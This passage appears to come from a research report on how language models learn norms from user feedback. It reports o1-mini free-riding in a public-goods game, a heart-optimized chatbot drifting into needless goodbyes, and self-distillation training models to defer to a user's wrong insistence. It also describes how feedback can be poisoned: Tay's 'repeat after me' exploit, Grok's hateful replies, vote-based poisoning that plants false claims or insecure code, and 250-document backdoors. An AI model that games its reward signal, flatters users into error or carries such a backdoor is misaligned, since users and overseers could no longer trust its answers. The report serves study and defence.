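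Some letters won much more often than others, even where individual agents showed no preference. When Llama 3.1 agents with no history chose between Q and M, they picked M 50.8% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss. After a match they nearly always kept their letter, and after a mismatch they nearly always switched. By the third interaction, though, they chose M about 56% of the time, because they responded differently to mirror-image histories. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M 85% of the time, but with the letters reversed it chose Q only 45% of the time. Repeated meetings then amplified the difference. Testing agents one at a time could therefore miss a bias that appears only in groups.

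The researchers also measured what share of a group must be committed dissenters, agents that always play another letter, to overturn an established convention. In the human experiments mentioned earlier, the threshold was about 25%. Among language models it ranged from 2%, a single dissenter in a group of 48, to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group had started with. Llama 3.1 groups that started with the less favored letter abandoned it without any dissenters. A convention that everyone follows can thus be very fragile without any sign of this in the group's earlier behavior.

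The naming game covers only part of what makes a norm. The experimenters awarded the points, a mismatch penalized both players equally, and no agent could express disapproval of another. The game also had no free riders, because matching a partner was in each agent's own interest.

### Language models that can punish

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had language models play a game in which they could gain by free-riding and could punish others for it. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent first chose between a group that allowed sanctions and one that did not. It then decided how many of its 20 tokens to put into the group's common pool, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally among the group's members. Members of the sanctioning group received another 20 tokens, which they could keep or spend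 on sanctions. Each token spent either gave another member one token or took away three.

If all seven agents join the group with sanctions, a member who contributes 20 tokens gets back about 4.6 of them (20 × 1.6/7), so she would be about 15.4 tokens better off keeping them. If she keeps them and each of the other six spends one token to punish her, she loses 18 tokens, which is more than she gained. At one token each, all six must punish her, because five would take only 15.

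The researchers compared the models with people who had played a similar game in an earlier study:

| Players | Average contribution (out of 20) | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 12.6 | 70.5% | 0.88 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 |

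Llama contributed about as much as people did but almost never punished. It and GPT-4o relied on rewards, which move a token from one member to another, whereas each punishment destroys four tokens. The models trained to reason at length before answering mostly did worse. OpenAI's o1-mini contributed a quarter of its tokens or less in 69% of cases, and the reasons it gave tended to be about its own payoff. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, but the GPT-6 simulations described earlier suggest the same pattern.

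Punishment can also fail to make agents cooperate. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) repeated a human experiment in which players could pay to punish one another after seeing what each had contributed. Punishment sustains cooperation among people, but it did not raise the language models' contributions at any model size. Agents that contributed more were punished more, which gives everyone a reason to contribute less. The models also showed almost no sign of retaliating, as the correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next ranged from −0.13 to +0.12.

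The contrast with the Classifier Norm Model suggests that giving agents the power to punish is not enough if they do not agree on what deserves punishment. Vinitsky and colleagues rewarded their agents for punishing whatever the group punished, and trained them on the consequences for hundreds of millions of steps. The language models had only a description of the game and a short history.

Wynn and colleagues found a similar weakness in language models that receive sanctions. The versions of their newcomer that followed the hidden rule best also copied more irrelevant quirks than the others. One newcomer that had to learn to include a certain symbol wrote itself a rule requiring that symbol, another symbol, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". Versions that compared accepted messages with rejected ones still copied quirks, though somewhat less. The researchers suggest designing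 systems that test whether the group would still have objected if one particular behavior had been different. The Classifier Norm Model did not need this test, because its designers had colored the agents to show the relevant behavior.

### What carries over to systems that people judge

The games provide good evidence that approval and disapproval can coordinate a group with no rule-maker, and that the group can benefit. They are weaker evidence that an assistant trained on users' reactions would learn good norms. The experimenters chose games in which coordination pays off and success can be measured in berries. A gardening forum has no comparable measure, so if its members settled on a poor norm, their reactions would show only that they approved of it.

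Punishment also works differently in the games. A zapped agent loses time and points, which gives it a reason to change, and the agents that punish it share the harvest. An assistant loses nothing when a user presses thumbs-down. It changes only if the developer trains it on the reaction, and many users who react have no stake in how it treats anyone else. The games also provide a more complete record. Every agent that chose not to zap another had it in range, so that choice was informative, whereas most of the forum's silent members may never have seen the joke.

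It is also hard to tell whether a system has learned a norm correctly. In the berry game, the classifiers soon predicted sanctions accurately, but this was partly because agents were adjusting their punishments to match the classifiers. The accuracy therefore did not show that the agents had independently arrived at the same standard. A reward model could look accurate in the same way if people press thumbs-down because they expect others to do so.

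The variation between runs may be the most useful warning for developers. Vinitsky and colleagues ran the same game 20 times and could see that the choice of color was partly an accident. A forum has only one history, so whatever norm its assistant learns will look like the community's own, even if it arose by accident. A developer could check by training several copies of the assistant, each on the reactions of a different random sample of early users. If some copies joke about dead tomatoes and others refuse to, the forum does not yet have a norm for the assistant to learn.

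## What live systems learn from their users' reactions

The agents in the berry and cleaning games could see the behavior they judged, but users of a live system often can't tell whether it did its job, and they react only when they feel like it. So even a sincere reaction may be weak evidence of whether the system behaved well.

*Cobot* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2002) describes a software agent that learned this way in LambdaMOO, a text-based virtual world where people met to chat. The agent used reinforcement learning to decide when to act unprompted, and the people around it could reward or punish what it did. It learned nontrivial preferences for a number of users, but it received little feedback. In five months, 254 people gave it 3,171 rewards and punishments, or about 12 each. *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2006) reports that Cobot was among the objects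 people there interacted with most, so lack of interest doesn't explain the shortage. With so few reactions per person, a learner has to pool them across people, and the reactions of people with different tastes can cancel out.

### Learning from single verdicts

Preference training usually relies on raters who compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. But a user normally sees only one answer and either likes it or doesn't. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu et al., 2024) introduced a method for training on these single verdicts. Its full name, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, refers to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who held that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point.

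For a request *x* and an answer *y*, the method measures how much more likely training has made that answer:

*r* = log [*π*(*y* | *x*) / *π*<sub>ref</sub>(*y* | *x*)],

where *π* is the model in training and *π*<sub>ref</sub> is a copy from before training. It compares *r* with a reference point *z*<sub>0</sub>, which measures how far the model has moved from the copy across all its possible answers to the request. The value of an example is then

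*v* = *λ*<sub>D</sub> *σ*(*β*(*r* − *z*<sub>0</sub>)) if the user approved, and

*v* = *λ*<sub>U</sub> *σ*(*β*(*z*<sub>0</sub> − *r*)) if the user disapproved.

The function *σ*(*t*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*t*</sup>) rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and *β* sets how quickly it levels off. The developer chooses the weights *λ*<sub>D</sub> for approvals and *λ*<sub>U</sub> for disapprovals. Training minimizes the average of *λ* − *v*, where *λ* is the weight for the given reaction, and so maximizes the total value.

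The model should make approved answers more likely, and disapproved answers less likely, than the overall change in its behavior would explain. If it raises the probability of an approved answer by changing its behavior everywhere, *z*<sub>0</sub> rises too and the objective does not improve, so it has to learn what distinguishes the answers people liked.

In experiments with models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or outperformed direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard method that needs pairs of answers. One model solved 53.5% of a set of school mathematics problems after KTO and 40.0% after DPO. On another model, KTO beat DPO even after the researchers discarded 90% of the approved answers. Han and colleagues trained reward models on public data and found that a model trained on single labeled answers predicted raters' preferences only about 3% less accurately than one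 trained on pairs.

A learner can therefore do without paired comparisons. These tests don't show whether users' clicks are as good as raters' labels, because both teams got their verdicts on single answers by splitting up existing comparisons. A judge had preferred each "approved" answer to an alternative, and a user's thumbs-up doesn't imply such a preference.

The weights can also change whether a behavior counts as approved or disapproved. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend setting them so that all approvals together count for 1 to 1.5 times as much as all disapprovals, though they suggest favoring disapprovals when the aim is to prevent harm such as toxic language. Suppose the gardening forum's members press thumbs-down 1,400 times and thumbs-up 600 times across all the assistant's answers. Under the main recommendation, each approval would count for 2.3 to 3.5 disapprovals. The jokes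 about dead plants, with 140 disapprovals and 60 approvals, would then count as neutral or better, because they did no worse than the assistant's average answer. This correction may be sensible if annoyed members are much more likely to react than contented ones, but the developer would be making it without knowing whether they are.

KTO also gives less weight to verdicts that conflict with what the model has already learned. With *β* = 0.1, an approved answer whose *r* is 50 below the reference point has less than 3% of the influence it would have at the reference point. Ethayarajh and colleagues consider this useful because such an approval may be a mistake, but they warn that KTO may also ignore correct examples that are hard to learn. If a few gardeners sincerely enjoy the jokes, KTO could discount their approvals much as it would discount accidental ones.

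### Predicting hearts

Han and colleagues chose hearts as their training signal after checking which reactions correlated with users returning to Meta's chatbot. When the share of messages that a new user gave a heart was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. The same difference in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds. Their reward model scored a reply with a heart higher than one without 85% of the time. Its average scores for ten earlier versions of the chatbot had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in the share of messages given hearts when real users tried those versions.

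The researchers then trained two new versions with different weights on predicted hearts and compared them to a baseline in live use, on at least a million prompts each.

| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Helpfulness score | Safety violations on test prompts | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (baseline) | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
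| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

Since users give hearts to only about one message in a thousand, the 28% gain amounts to about 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. The side effects reached many more conversations. Both new versions were more cheerful than the baseline and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The version with the higher weight sometimes said goodbye for no reason. When one user typed gibberish, it wished them well and said "Bye!" turn after turn.

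Like thumbs-up, hearts often come at the end of a pleasant conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one, so the reward model favored goodbyes. It also sometimes scored proper refusals low and was poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones. Han and colleagues concluded that the model was probably useful only for tone and style. The live results fit that conclusion, since hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship, where tone is much of what users want.

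### Learning from the next message

A user who writes "not the time for jokes, just tell me how often to water" tells the model what was wrong with its response, which a heart or a thumbs-down can't do. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) train models directly on such messages, without ratings or a reward model.

Their method has the model reassess its own earlier reply in hindsight. It shows the model the original request *x* together with the user's next message *o*, and computes how likely each word of the old reply *y* would have been. For word number *i* (strictly a token, which may be only part of a word), the learning signal is

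*A*<sub>*i*</sub> = log [*π*(*y*<sub>*i*</sub> | *x*, *o*, *y*<sub><*i*</sub>) / *π*(*y*<sub>*i*</sub> | *x*, *y*<sub><*i*</sub>)],

where *y*<sub><*i*</sub> stands for the words before it. Suppose a word in the joke had a probability of 0.6 at first and 0.1 once the model has seen the complaint. The signal is log(0.1/0.6), or about −1.8, so training makes the word less likely. A word in the watering advice might go from 0.5 to 0.55, for a signal of only about +0.1. Researchers call this self-distillation, because the model learns from a better-informed version of itself. It offers a partial answer to the problem of tying a reaction to a behavior, provided the model understands the complaint.

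Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on 14,000 real conversations, selected because users had expressed dissatisfaction, asked for revisions or otherwise given feedback. Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, improved modestly on all five main tests. For example, its instruction-following score rose from 83.9% to 85.0%. A model half that size gained more on general answer quality (37.9 to 46.1), but its score on hard mathematics and coding prompts fell from 9.0 to 7.8. Training Qwen3-8B on a random sample of conversations instead produced smaller gains, and its score on those hard prompts fell slightly.

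The method can also adapt a model to one person quickly. After 50 exchanges with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, a judge model chose the adapted model's answers over the original's more than 85% of the time. When the simulated user's taste reversed after 250 exchanges, the model soon adapted to the new one. Messages unrelated to the previous answer, such as an arithmetic question after a draft email, produced almost no learning signal.

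The researchers acknowledge that the method cannot by itself distinguish benign signals from adversarial ones. Sincere users can also make the model's advice worse. The researchers show that, under simplifying assumptions, self-distillation maximizes whatever the user in the conversation values. Suppose a gardener insists that her tomatoes need water three times a day, and the model tends to give in when people insist. Once the model takes her reply into account, it becomes less likely to give its original, correct advice. The method then trains that deference into the model's default behavior.

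### Deciding what a message should change

Even a clear and correct complaint may apply only to one person or one request. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) splits each message into separate points and sorts them by their relation to the original request. A point is a "Fix" if every answer that fully satisfies the request must meet it, as with a factual correction. It is a "Spec", or optional refinement, if only some of those answers meet it, as with a request for a kitchen analogy. Anything unclear, contradictory or unrelated is "Null", such as a request for an unrelated poem.

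Qwen3-8B classed 19% of the points in a collection of real users' messages as Fix, 43% as Spec and 38% as Null. These are a small model's judgments, but if they are roughly right, about four in five points gave no reason to change how the assistant treats all users.

Li and colleagues then trained two small add-ons to the model. The Generalist learns from Fixes and changes the default answer. The Specialist takes the request and the default answer, and either keeps the answer or proposes a refinement. On a benchmark with simulated feedback, the add-ons raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 49.2 to 55.9, while self-distillation on whole messages raised it only to 49.6. The Specialist also had to be trained on examples where no refinement was needed. Without them, a second model's instruction-following score fell from 69.7% to 57.6%, probably because the Specialist kept adding refinements nobody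 had asked for.

Gains were smaller with feedback from real users, which raised the second model's win rate against the answers in the original conversations by about one percentage point. Li and colleagues had another model check whether feedback was relevant, identified a problem, and was specific enough to act on. Feedback met all three criteria in 97.0% of tasks with simulated users and 50.4% with real users. Matching the two sets by type of task narrowed the gap only slightly. Experiments with simulated users, including the one that showed rapid adaptation to one person's taste, may therefore make learning from reactions look easier than it is.

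The sorting also depends on the model's existing standards for a good answer. A model that treats jokes as a matter of style would class an objection to the tomato joke as a Spec, even if the whole forum objected. Repeated complaints could teach the Specialist to remove such jokes, but the method doesn't record who complained, so it can't distinguish a norm that many members share from one persistent member's taste.

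### Learning from what people keep

Users also react by correcting the system's output. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) used these corrections to train the autocomplete model in CodeBuddy, Tencent's coding assistant. When the model makes a suggestion, the system records the code just before and just after the cursor. Once the programmer has moved elsewhere, it treats the code now between those two pieces as the right answer. A language model trims this to what the programmer needed at the time, and filters remove faulty or unsafe code.

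CodeBuddy had more than 10,000 daily users at Tencent Cloud, who made about 2.7 million requests a day, but the main training set had only 50,000 examples. Over five months of improvements to this process, the share of suggestions that programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%, and among users outside the company it rose from 25.0% to 37.6%. The share of all code that came from the model also rose, from 35.2% to 38.3%, so the higher acceptance rate can't be due only to the tool staying silent when it was unsure. Dong and colleagues did include examples in which the right output was nothing.

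A rejection shows only that the suggestion was wrong, but a finished edit also shows the answer the programmer wanted. Programmers are also responsible for producing code that works, but they may still leave a quick workaround in place. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the system could learn this workaround as if it were the best solution.

Companies also describe learning from live use most fully for coding tools, such as Cursor's. Evidence for general chatbots is more sporadic, and includes Meta's test with heart reactions and OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update it withdrew.

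### A year of nightly lessons

Small errors in reading reactions may do little damage in one round of training but a great deal over many rounds. Kongsilp tested this in 127 runs, some lasting a simulated year. Each day a small language model attempted 30 tasks, and each night the system retrained an add-on to the model on the attempts a judge had accepted, along with recent earlier ones. The runs differed mainly in who the judge was.

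In most runs the model shopped in a simulated store of 1,000 products, and a simulated user commented on the result. The test score, from 0 to 100, measured how well its purchases matched 50 requests that it never practiced. In the first comparison, each judge had five runs of two weeks, though one run of the model judging itself crashed:

| Judge | What the judge used | Average score on day 14 |
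|---|---|---|
| True outcome | The store's own score for the purchase | 63.2 |
| User's stated verdict | The user's reaction, read without error | 41.6 |
| The model itself | Its own steps and purchase | 27.0 |
| The model itself, hearing the user | The same, plus the user's words | 23.1 |
| None (no training) | Nothing | 14.2 |

The models that judged themselves without seeing the user's words reached 55 after a week, then lost most of their gains. Five models that judged themselves with the user's words in view continued for a year. They peaked at about 52 around day 6 and ended at 5, while a model that learned from true outcomes ended at 61. The users' stated verdicts produced at most seven lessons per run, but none was a failure, and three of the five runs reached 54 or more.

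Kongsilp then had a separate model judge the work from the user's request and reaction, without seeing the work itself. This judge stayed fixed, so the model being trained could not change how it scored. An early version did fairly well with users who reacted plainly. The next experiment used more realistic simulated users, who were sometimes vague, moved on without comment, or gave up politely. One asked for men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60. The model bought nothing, and the user thanked it warmly for trying to help and left. The second version of the judge gave this reaction the top score, with 92% confidence.

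Three of that version's five runs collapsed after the first night, when each trained on one to three of these polite give-ups. Their scores fell to between 0 and 3 and never recovered, while the other two runs reached 55 and 57. A few examples could do this much harm partly because the skill was simple. Untrained models completed a purchase in only 19% of test tasks, and models trained on true outcomes did so in 99%, but their purchases matched the requests no better. They had mostly learned to press the buy button, and training on an attempt that ended without a purchase taught models not to press it.

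The third version of the reader first checked whether a reaction gave a clear verdict on the result, and then whether that verdict was good or bad. On recorded reactions, it misclassified 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints as success, compared with 15.8% for the second version. But it recognized only 59% of plain acceptances, down from 70%. Four of its five runs scored between 53 and 60 on day 14. The fifth had collapsed after learning from a single give-up on the first night.

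The four surviving runs then declined to between 9 and 22 by day 60, even though at most 10% of their lessons were failures. They learned from about two attempts a day, compared with about 20 for the runs that used true outcomes. Having so few lessons may explain the decline, but Kongsilp did not test whether a model limited to two correct lessons a day would also decline.

The third version of the reader also judged the customer-service runs. Customers in these runs could not see the database, and they thanked the agent for the failures that made up 80% of its lessons. In one conversation, the agent failed to cancel a customer's flights, and the customer said they needed nothing else. The larger of two models, with 1.7 billion parameters, completed 23% of test tasks at the start and 4% after 30 days. When it learned from true outcomes instead, its overall score still fell to 13%. About three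 quarters of those correct lessons came from airline tasks, which were easier for the models. The model improved at airline tasks but got worse at retail tasks and at telecom tasks, which it never practiced.

Across 97 of the two-week shopping runs, those with a larger share of failures among their lessons tended to have lower final scores (rank correlation −0.81). This correlation overstates the effect, because a model that has already collapsed produces only failures to learn from. Without the runs that used true outcomes, the correlation was −0.61. The first night gives a cleaner comparison, since all runs started at about the same level. Of the 20 shopping runs that used a separate reader, seven learned from a failure that night, and six of those ended at 3 or below. Of the other 13, only one ended below 28, and that run had never accepted a lesson.

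The models were tiny by current standards, and every user was simulated. Kongsilp also designed the third reader after seeing the second one fail, and its instructions included an example almost identical to the shopper's polite farewell. A larger model with a subtler skill might keep that skill despite a few bad training examples.

### When thanks is evidence of success

Simple arithmetic shows how much a learner can infer from approval. Let *s* be the share of attempts that succeed, *a* the chance that the system records approval after a success, and *b* the chance that it does so after a failure. Among the approvals it records, the odds of success to failure are

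[*s* / (1 − *s*)] × (*a* / *b*).

The reaction contributes the ratio *a*/*b*. Before any training, Kongsilp's reader recorded approval after 50% of successful retail conversations and 6% of failed ones, a ratio of about 8. For airline conversations the figures were 6% and 30%, a ratio of 0.2, so approval was evidence of failure. One likely reason is that the right answer to some airline customers was to refuse their request. Meta's reward model gave some proper refusals low scores for much the same reason.

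The formula also helps explain why early mistakes are so dangerous, since the approvals an agent receives are less reliable when it succeeds less often. With a ratio of 8, about 89% of recorded approvals are correct if the agent succeeds at half its tasks, but only about 48% are correct if it succeeds at one in ten.

Approval is informative only if the user can see the outcome and gives a clear verdict on it, and the system reads that verdict correctly. Customers who could not see the database thanked the agent for failures, which raised *b*. The shoppers who gave up politely were judging only the effort, not the result. Careless reading of verdicts raises *b*, while cautious reading lowers both *a* and *b* and leaves the model little to learn from. Programmers' edits largely meet these conditions, because programmers can run the code and the text they leave needs little interpretation.

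Users are often better judges of manners than of facts. The gardener knows at once that the joke about her tomatoes annoyed her, and if enough members react the same way, their disapproval helps make such jokes inappropriate in that forum. She can't tell from the conversation whether the watering advice is right, and by the time the plants recover or die, she may have forgotten who gave it. A developer could therefore let users' reactions shape the assistant's jokes but check its advice against a source that doesn't depend on those reactions. Kongsilp similarly recommends that a system trust a user's verdict only where the user could check the result.

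## How few people it takes to corrupt the signal

Most of the misleading reactions described so far came from sincere people. In feedback poisoning, someone gives dishonest reactions through the normal user interface to change what a system learns. The usual example is Microsoft's chatbot Tay, though people often read more into that case than the evidence supports. Later experiments are more informative about how many dishonest votes it takes.

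### Tay's sixteen hours

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated a 19-year-old American, on Twitter and two messaging services on March 23, 2016. It was aimed at people aged 18 to 24. Microsoft said it had cleaned and filtered the public data it used to build the bot, according to CNNMoney (2016). Tay was also supposed to learn from its users. Fortune (2016) reported on launch day that the bot would get smarter as more people talked to it, and would record conversations to tailor its speech to each person. One of its developers told BuzzFeed that talking to Tay would teach it to speak more appropriately (quoted in Walker, 2016).

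Users of the anonymous message board 4chan started a thread about Tay that morning. The blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016) reconstructs what happened next from posts and screenshots. For nearly six hours, people baited the bot more or less at random, which amused them but did Tay little harm. Then a Twitter user discovered that Tay would repeat any text after the words "repeat after me", and five minutes later someone explained this on 4chan. Tay was soon praising Hitler and abusing feminists. It signed off shortly after midnight (Quartz, *Microsoft’s AI millennial chatbot became a racist jerk*), after 16 hours online and more than 96,000 tweets (New America, *The Perfect Tweetstorm*).

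Microsoft blamed a coordinated effort to abuse Tay's "commenting skills", in a statement quoted in DW's *A racist machine*. Microsoft's head of research, Peter Lee, later apologized and wrote that the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made a "critical oversight for this specific attack". *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016) points out that Lee did not explain what the oversight was. Microsoft never published how Tay learned.

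### What Tay is evidence for

The best-supported explanation for many of Tay's worst tweets is that users asked it to repeat them. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) reached this conclusion but also reported that some of the stranger tweets came unprompted. In the best-known example, a user asked only whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, and Tay answered that Gervais had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism".

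People disagree about what that answer shows. An *IEEE Spectrum* article, reprinted by the AI Incident Database, presents it as a sign that Tay had absorbed the trolls' language. The blog Exploring Possibility Space considers it a typical error for software that builds sentences from a large body of text, so it could have happened without any trolls. The blog's author had first written that the copied phrases became part of Tay's vocabulary, but withdrew the claim the same day after looking for cases where Tay reused them and finding none. Without access to Tay's code, the author could not rule out that Tay had learned something from the campaign.

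There is also some evidence that Tay did learn. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) announced a catalog of such attacks, developed with the nonprofit MITRE and others. The catalog's case studies (Hack Liberty hosts a copy) classify Tay as a case of poisoned training data and state that the bot trained on its conversations with Twitter users. So users could probably change Tay's behavior, but this doesn't show which of the offensive tweets came from training and which from copying.

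The evidence that Tay learned from approval is weaker still. Harvard's *Tay* suggests only that likes "may have" provided feedback. The trolls mostly gave Tay words to repeat rather than approving or disapproving of what it had said, so Tay is poor evidence about systems that learn from votes. These accounts also don't establish how many people took part, so the case can't show how few are enough.

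The Tay episode does show how quickly a hostile group can find the weakest part of a public system and share the discovery. The delay that Leibo and colleagues suggest before a system applies a new norm would not have stopped Tay from copying what users wrote, because copying required no learning. A year earlier, Coca-Cola had a bot that retweeted fans' messages, and Gawker Media got it to retweet passages from *Mein Kampf*, according to another article in Fortune (2016).

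A lesser-known story is a closer example of a corrupted norm. Exploring Possibility Space quotes an unverified online forum comment by a developer whose own chatbot became "casually racist" a day or two after it went live. The developer said the logs showed that one vitriolic user had changed how the bot talked to everyone. After several months of conversation with other people, the bot was much less racist but still lapsed occasionally.

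### Grok in July 2025

Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, failed publicly in a similar way nine years later. On July 8, 2025, it praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length xAI's explanation, which was much fuller than Microsoft's. xAI said an update the previous night had restored some old instructions, including ones to reflect the tone and context of the post Grok was answering and to keep its reply engaging. For the 16 hours the update was live, Grok followed earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, when it should have refused or answered responsibly.

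xAI described the cause as "independent of the underlying language model", in a statement that appears in iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). Musk's own comments complicate this. In a post that Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI Apologizes for Grok's Antisemitic Rants That Praised Hitler* (2025) reproduces, Musk described spending hours on the problem with the system prompt, only to find "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". Both explanations could be right if the instructions brought out tendencies that the model had already acquired from its training data.

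Neither explanation involves retraining on users' votes. According to xAI, hateful posts influenced Grok because it read them just before replying, and the company could fix the problem by removing the instructions. If dishonest votes had changed the model's weights, xAI would have had to retrain the model or restore an earlier version. The assistant in the gardening forum could fail the same way as Grok. If it is prompted to match the tone of each thread, one abusive member can make it abusive in that thread without voting, but it will still be polite in the next one.

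### One user with a vote

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a user can corrupt a model through feedback alone, as Tay is often taken to illustrate. The attacker is an ordinary user who chooses what to ask and which answers to vote up or down. The attacker can't write the model's answers, see the training data or change how the company trains the model. The attacker's votes go into the same dataset as other users' honest votes.

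A vote can strengthen only what the model has already said, so the attacker first has to get the model to say something false. When asked in a suitable way, GPT-5 gave the attacker's answer in 43% of trials, and the two smaller models in the study gave it in 47% and 68%. The attacker then rewards the false answer, and training may lead the model to repeat it in conversations where nobody is trying to elicit it.

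The main experiments used KTO, a method that learns from single verdicts, to train Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters. A public preference dataset stood in for the honest users. In the standard setup, the researchers poisoned 200 of 2,000 training examples. They tried to make the model treat invented animals as real, repeat false financial news, and write code that skips a standard security check. They tested it by having it choose between a sound answer and the attacker's, and by letting it answer freely.

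| What the attacker promoted | Chose the attacker's answer | Gave it when answering freely |
|---|---|---|
| Invented animals | 51–65% (5% before the attack) | Reverted to its earlier knowledge |
| False financial news | 81% (34% without poisoned votes) | Reverted to its earlier knowledge |
| Insecure code | 53% | 60% |

Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a developer who relied on that kind of test would not have noticed the attack.

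Hillel and colleagues then diluted the false financial news with more honest feedback. They mixed 100 poisoned examples, which one determined person could submit as votes in an afternoon, with 10,000 clean ones. The model still chose the false headline 73% of the time, compared with 34% when there were no poisoned examples.

However, the 73% figure comes from the easier test, in which the model chooses between two options. A model that picks a false headline there may never mention it to someone who asks about the stock market. When the model answered freely, the invented animals and false news had no effect in datasets of 1,000 to 5,000 examples, even when 40% of the examples were poisoned. In a preliminary run, the model gave poisoned answers 16% of the time, but half of the 10,000 examples were poisoned, and few attackers could supply that share of a company's feedback.

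Insecure code was different. Hillel and colleagues think this is because the model could already write code with and without the security check, so the votes only had to change which version it tended to write. To make it assert that an invented animal exists, the votes had to override what it had learned. If they are right, corrupting a norm may be more like the insecure code case. A model can already joke about dead tomatoes, flatter people or insult them, and a poisoner would only have to make it do so more often. The researchers did not test any of these behaviors, so this remains a guess.

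The training method also mattered. When the researchers replaced KTO with DPO, which trains on pairs of answers, they reported 11% for the invented animals in the forced-choice test and 5% in free answers. They do not make clear whether the 11% is the rate itself or an increase over the original model. They call the effects comparable to those under KTO, but on either reading 11% is far below the 51–65% under KTO. DPO can therefore be poisoned too, but the result gives some reason to think that it is harder to poison.

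It is also uncertain how well the results apply to a large commercial system. The models tested were small, and companies combine votes with other training signals and may have safeguards that the researchers could not test. Meta's reward model for heart reactions learned from a million examples, so 100 poisoned ones would make up 0.01% of its data, a hundredth of the smallest share in the tests described here.

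### Why honest votes fail to cancel false ones

Hillel and colleagues suggest that 10,000 honest votes can't outweigh 100 dishonest ones because the honest votes mostly concern other subjects. Each poisoned example pushes the model in the same direction. Votes on recipes or poems have almost nothing to do with the stock market, so they push the model in no consistent direction on that subject, if they push it at all.

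A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose each of *n* poisoned votes pushes the model toward a false claim by an amount *a*. Each of *N* honest votes on other subjects pushes it slightly toward or away from the claim, at random, by a typical amount *s*. The poisoned votes add up to *na*. The honest ones largely cancel each other out, and their sum is typically only about *s*√*N*. The false signal therefore dominates when

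*na* > *s*√*N*.

With *a* = 1, *s* = 0.1, *n* = 100 and *N* = 10,000, the poisoned votes add up to 100 and the honest ones to about 10. The honest votes' random sum would reach 100 only if there were a million of them, and it would be as likely to support the false claim as to oppose it. But an honest vote on the claim itself opposes it by the full amount *a*, so 100 of those would cancel the poisoned votes.

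The calculation assumes that the developer trains on every vote once. If the developer instead samples a fixed number of votes at random, each additional honest vote lowers the chance of drawing a poisoned one, so the poisoned share matters more.

A system's protection therefore depends on how many honest people react to the same behavior. Reversing the gardening forum's verdict on tomato jokes took 81 extra votes. But suppose members ask about a rare orchid disease 500 times a year and react to 1% of the answers. Six dishonest reactions would then outnumber the five honest ones. The assistant's behavior in common situations is thus harder to corrupt than its behavior in rare ones, which the developer is also least likely to check.

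Low reaction rates make this worse. If ordinary users react to one message in a thousand, as with hearts on Meta's chatbot, a person who reacts to every message casts as many votes as a thousand equally active users. The poisoner could also spread the votes over Sybil accounts, which one party runs to look like many independent people, so that no single account stands out.

### A fixed number or a fixed share

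Research on other kinds of training data supports the idea that the number of poisoned examples can matter more than their share. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They planted a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish only when a prompt contained a particular trigger.

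One hundred poisoned documents were not enough to create the backdoor, but 250 were enough at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. The researchers found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how often the backdoor worked.

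Backdoors especially favor the attacker because clean data almost never contains the trigger, so it rarely contradicts the poisoned examples. Someone trying to corrupt a norm about jokes lacks this advantage, because honest users keep seeing the jokes and reacting to them. The attacker in Souly and colleagues' study could also write the training text, whereas a voter can only react to what the model produces. Further training on clean data slowly weakened one of their backdoors, and they did not test whether any would survive a company's usual safety training.

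The pattern also doesn't hold for every attack. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) found that success depended on the percentage of poisoned data, with 2,000 poisoned examples in 5,000 working about as well as 4,000 in 10,000. A developer therefore can't assume that a large dataset will dilute an attack, or that 250 bad examples will always be enough to corrupt a model.

### Manipulated leaderboards

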